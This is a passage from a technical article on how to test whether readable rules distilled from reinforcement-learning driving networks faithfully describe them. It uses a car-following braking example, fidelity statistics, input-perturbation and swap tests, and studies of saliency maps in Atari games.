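In a second simulation, a network controls the same car. Suppose it has learned to respond to the leader, but only when it has to. From the gap $s$, its own speed $v$ and the leader's speed $v_\ell$, it in effect computes how hard it would have to brake to stop 2.5 m behind a leader that is braking at 2 m/s²:

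$$b = \frac{v^2/2}{s-2.5+v_\ell^2/4}$$

If $b$ is below 1.25 m/s², the network holds 4 m/s. Otherwise it brakes at the rate $b$. In steady traffic $b$ is $8/(4+4)=1$, so the network keeps its speed. It also doesn't react if the leader briefly slows to 3.5 m/s. The rule and the network therefore drive identically, with the same actions, scores and diagrams.

Now the leader brakes at 2 m/s² and stops after two seconds, having travelled 4 m. The table gives the automated car's speed in m/s and its gap to the leader in metres. The last column shows the results for the rule with a failsafe, which limits the car to speeds from which it can still stop 2.5 m behind the leader if both brake at 4.5 m/s².

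| Seconds | Leader's speed | Rule | Network | Rule with failsafe |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 4.0 | 4.0, gap 6.5 | 4.0, gap 6.5 | 4.0, gap 6.5 |
| 1 | 2.0 | 4.0, gap 5.5 | 3.3, gap 5.7 | 4.0, gap 5.5 |
| 2 | 0 | 4.0, gap 2.5 | 2.0, gap 4.1 | 2.0, gap 3.0 |
| 2.6 | 0 | hits the leader at 4.0 | 1.2, gap 3.1 | 0, gap 2.5 |
| 4 | 0 | – | 0, gap 2.5 | 0, gap 2.5 |

The network brakes the car at a steady 1.25 m/s², starting after 0.4 seconds. Without a failsafe, the car controlled by the rule hits the standing car at full speed.

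With the failsafe on, the two cars' records are nearly identical. Both cars travel 8 m and stop 2.5 m behind the leader without crashing, and their average speeds over the first four seconds are equal. Only the braking differs. The failsafe waits about 1.5 seconds and then brakes at up to 4.5 m/s², more than three times as hard as the network. The driver behind would notice the harder braking, but a table of average speeds and collisions would not show it.

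Yan and colleagues ran all their simulations with SUMO's full safety checks, so their comparison cannot show whether the ring network had learned to brake for the car ahead or relied on the simulator to brake, as Wu and colleagues' linear controller did.

### Comparing actions in the same states

The most common test gives the rule and the network the same observations and counts how often they choose the same action. Qian and Zhao define fidelity in this way, and so does *ReShap* (2026), a more recent method for turning networks into readable models:

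$$F = \frac{1}{|S|}\sum_{s\in S} \mathbb{1}\{\pi_{\text{rule}}(s)=\pi_{\text{network}}(s)\}$$

$S$ is the set of states tested, and the term in the sum is 1 if the two actions are equal and 0 otherwise. Accelerations are hardly ever exactly equal, so *ORCAID* (2026) uses the mean squared difference for them instead.

Fidelity depends on which states are used to measure it. In a hypothetical run of 1,000 seconds, or 10,000 decisions, the leader makes the emergency stop once and moves off again as soon as the car behind has stopped. The network brakes for 3.2 seconds, and in those 32 decisions the rule would hold the car's speed or accelerate. The rule matches the network in the other 9,968 decisions, so its fidelity is 99.7 per cent.

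Even if a rule agrees with the network in every state tested, the two may disagree in other states. If a test finds no disagreement in $n$ independent states, the true rate of disagreement is below about $3/n$ with 95 per cent confidence. For 10,000 states this limit is 0.03 per cent, which at ten decisions a second still allows one disagreement every five or six minutes. The real limit is higher because successive states in a drive are nearly identical, so they aren't independent. It also applies only to traffic like that in the sample.

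A better test would therefore use states from both the network's drives and the rule's own drives, report the results for each separately, and break them down by action. Soares and colleagues did only the breakdown by action, while Verma and colleagues used states from the program's own laps for fitting but not for the final test.

The rate of agreement between a rule and a network also needs a baseline. A good one would be the rate of agreement between two networks trained in the same way from different starting weights. If those networks agree on 70 per cent of decisions, a rule that agrees with one of them on 68 per cent is about as close to it as the other network is.

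### Changing one input at a time

An experimenter can also change one reading, hold the others fixed, and measure how much the acceleration changes. In the example, the gap stays at 6.5 m and the car's own speed at 4 m/s, while the leader's speed is set to 1 m/s. The network brakes at 1.9 m/s², whereas the rule gives zero acceleration. This single measurement disproves the claim that the network merely holds its speed, without requiring a crash or a long simulation.

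The change to an input has to be large enough to affect what the network does. In the example, the network still does nothing when the leader's speed is 3.5 m/s, so an experimenter who tried only small changes would conclude that the leader has no influence. Methods that rate inputs by their gradient have the same weakness, since at 4 m/s in steady traffic the gradient of the output with respect to the leader's speed is exactly zero.

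Lichtlé and colleagues came closest to this test on a policy for real roads. Before their four-car experiment, they mapped the network's responses and compared them with those of the IDM instead of an extracted rule. A description such as "stay three seconds behind" would leave out the fault that the maps showed at long gaps.

A related test is to withhold information. Saulières describes an experiment by Wäldchen and colleagues in which a player of the board game Connect Four sees only the squares that an explanation marks as important. The explanation is good if the player can still win. For the ring, one could replace the leader's speed and the gap with constants in the network's input. If the network used only its own car's speed to hold a fixed speed, it would drive as before.

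### Why saliency maps often fail such tests

A saliency map marks the parts of a network's input where a change would most affect its output. For a network that plays a video game, the map may highlight the ball or an enemy, and researchers often conclude that the network is "looking at" that object for a reason a person would understand. Atrey and colleagues collected 46 such claims from 11 papers. Forty proposed an explanation of the network's behaviour, but only three came with any further experiment to support it.

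Atrey and colleagues then experimented on networks trained for two Atari games, one network per game, using versions of the games in which they could move objects at will. In *Breakout*, a player bounces a ball against a wall of bricks, and many people believe that trained networks learn to dig a tunnel through the wall and aim for it. The saliency map highlighted the tunnel. But when the researchers shifted the bricks sideways, moving the tunnel with them, the highlight became weaker or stronger depending on the direction. The network's response depended heavily on location, and the map was not evidence of a general skill of aiming at tunnels.

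In saliency maps of a network playing the maze game *Amidar*, the displayed score was often as salient as the player's figure. The researchers changed the displayed score in four ways, such as freezing it or replacing it with random numbers. All four changes reduced the network's points, by different amounts, but the saliency maps hardly changed. So the network depended on the displayed score, but the maps did not show which changes would harm its play.

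In the same game, enemies seemed to become more salient as they approached, as expected if the network had learned to avoid them, but this pattern was at best weak across 1,000 recorded frames. For one of the five enemies, the correlation between distance and saliency was −0.28 and very unlikely to be due to chance. It shrank to −0.03 when the researchers changed that enemy's distance themselves, so the recorded pattern must have come from something else that varied with distance.

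The failures come from two games and one training method, so they do not prove that every saliency map misleads. Atrey and colleagues conclude that the maps are useful for finding hypotheses, which then need testing. Time-space diagrams are also useful for finding hypotheses, and those need testing too.

Their way of testing also suits driving. They changed the state of the game and then rendered a new picture from it, whereas saliency methods blur or mask pixels and can produce pictures that the game would never show. Changing one number in the input to a network that receives the positions of all 22 cars may likewise put two cars in the same place. Moving a car in the simulator avoids this, though it changes two gaps at once. Moving all the cars ten metres round the ring changes every position but nothing that matters to traffic, so a network that has learned how the ring works should act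 as before.

### Swapping the rule in during a run

An error in a single decision can later grow or cancel out, so its initial size can be misleading. To test its effect, researchers can run the simulation with the network, save the complete state at some moment, and continue from there twice with the same random numbers, once with the network and once with the rule. They can then measure how far the two runs drift apart in speed and position, and how soon.

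When the swap happens matters more than how long it lasts. In steady traffic at 4 m/s, the two runs in the example would stay identical for hours. If the swap comes as the leader begins to brake and the failsafe is off, the runs differ by 2 m/s in speed and 1.6 m in gap after two seconds. Yan and colleagues scored performance only in settled traffic, where such a difference would hardly show.

*ORCAID*, which studies general control tasks, comes close to swapping the network for rules. It extracts rules from a network, mirrors them to cover symmetrical situations, and lets the mirrored rules override the network there. If the reward rises, the network was weak in those situations. This is meant to improve the policy, but the same procedure with unaltered rules would test whether they explain the network. Overriding the network only in certain situations, such as at gaps above 10 m, would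 also show where the rules and the network differ.

### Trying unfamiliar traffic

A rule that describes how a network works should succeed and fail under the same conditions as the network. Any one fixed speed suits a ring of only one length, but the small network of Wu and colleagues adapted even to ring lengths outside its training range. "Hold one speed" is therefore wrong as a general description of that network, however well the rule scores when the speed is retuned for each ring.

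An evaluation of a simple rule should measure its agreement with the network as well as its score. *Faithful to What?* (2025) trained a network to predict house prices, using homes in the middle 80 per cent of the income range, and fitted a linear model to the network's output. The linear model's fidelity to the network stayed stable in the middle range and among the highest incomes, even though the network's own accuracy changed. Among the lowest incomes, fidelity fell to 0.289. Close agreement between a simple model and a network therefore does not guarantee that either is right about new cases.

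Most driving studies have tested only the rule or only the network under changed conditions. For example, Yan and colleagues varied the simulated drivers for the bottleneck rule but not for the network. Even when a rule and a network both succeed on new roads, the reason may simply be that both drive cautiously. Rajabpour and colleagues found that racing networks trained to drive cautiously coped with unfamiliar tracks much as the programs had.

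### What researchers measure now

Few studies include tests like these. Of the 238 papers on explainable reinforcement learning that Saulières counted, 55 compare their explanations with those of another method, and 55 include a user study. Researchers have no common measure of an explanation's quality. One proposal that Saulières cites uses four measures: the difference in performance between the network and its readable copy, the copy's simplicity, the number of features an explanation uses, and its stability. None of them tests whether the copy and the network choose the same actions.

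*Critic-Driven Voronoi-Quantization for Distilling Deep RL Policies to Explainable Models* (2026) criticises most distillation methods for only minimising the distance between the behaviour of the original and distilled policies, although reinforcement learning also supplies the value of each action. VIPER's weights were an early use of these values. In the braking example, they would give the 32 wrong decisions far more influence than their 0.3 per cent share.

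Readability is equally hard to measure. In *Evaluating Interpretable Reinforcement Learning by Distilling Policies into Programs*, Kohler, Delfosse and colleagues (2025) propose avoiding the expense of human raters by translating policies into programs in a common language and measuring how long each takes to run and how much memory it needs. The ring rule would do very well on both measures because it makes one comparison and stores one number. But these measures describe only the program, and would be the same if the program had nothing to do with the network.

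User studies can also measure how well people understand a rule without measuring whether the rule matches the network. Qian and Zhao asked 30 people with training in reinforcement learning to work out which action a decision tree would choose and to rate their trust in it. Someone could answer every question correctly and still predict the network badly. The tree's inputs also had no names, so a typical test in the tree was whether "feature 12" was at most 14,173.

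### When the rule replaces the network

Fidelity to the network matters much less if the rule itself will drive the car. Engineers then need to know whether the rule is safe and performs well, which they can test directly. A rule that agrees with its network half the time may be the better controller. In the braking example, "hold 4 m/s" hits the car ahead, so it is unfit for the road even if it matches some network perfectly. Fidelity becomes relevant again only if somebody offers the network's safety record as evidence for the rule, because the network may act differently from the rule.

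Rudin (2018), in *Stop Explaining Black Box Machine Learning Models for High Stakes Decisions*, argues that models people can understand should replace black boxes from the start. In medicine and criminal justice, people use opaque models and then build further models to explain them, which Rudin says is likely to perpetuate bad practice and could do great harm. *The Secrets of Machine Learning* (2019) goes further, questioning whether high-stakes decisions ever require a black box and saying that most people never try to build an equally accurate readable model.

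Some driving results support this view. For example, a small tree matched much larger networks on the simulated stretch of Interstate 94.

Other results, however, suggest that an equally good readable policy may not exist for every task, or that nobody may know how to find it. The racing program, for example, was much slower than its network on the hard track. *Critic-Driven Voronoi-Quantization* also points out that it is difficult to judge beforehand how complicated a policy has to be, so an engineer who commits to a short tree may learn only much later that it was too short.

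A network can be useful even to someone who fully accepts Rudin's argument. Without a network to imitate, the search found no program that could finish the hard racing track. The network is used here as a design tool, and the finished car runs only the program. A readable policy can still be unsafe, though readability does make the fault in "hold 4 m/s" easy to spot.

The strongest practical objection to using readable policies instead of networks is that networks already drive cars. The learned controller on Interstate 24 ran in about a hundred cars, and telling its operators to use a readable policy next time would not help anyone who has to judge the current controller.

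### When the network keeps driving

An auditor who reads a rule in place of the network can reject a good network or, worse, approve a dangerous one. Given "hold 4 m/s" as a description of the network in the braking example, the auditor would reject a car that brakes gently and in good time. Now suppose a network ignores the car ahead and has only ever driven with a failsafe. Its diagrams show a car that stops behind its leader, so an observer writes down "follows the car ahead and brakes when it brakes", and the auditor approves it. If the failsafe in the production car works differently, the auditor can't tell from the rule that the car is dangerous.

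A rule meant for an auditor should therefore come with its agreement with the network for each action, the results with the failsafe off, and the range of speeds, gaps and traffic in which it was compared with the network, because outside that range the rule is a guess about what the network does.

The rule can also run alongside the network without controlling the car. The car's computer would calculate the acceleration from each and record every moment when the two differ by more than, say, 1 m/s². In the braking example, it would make the first record after 0.4 seconds, more than two seconds before a car controlled by the rule would have hit the car ahead. Each record comes from a situation that the rule does not explain, and collecting them over thousands of kilometres would show how common such situations are on real roads.
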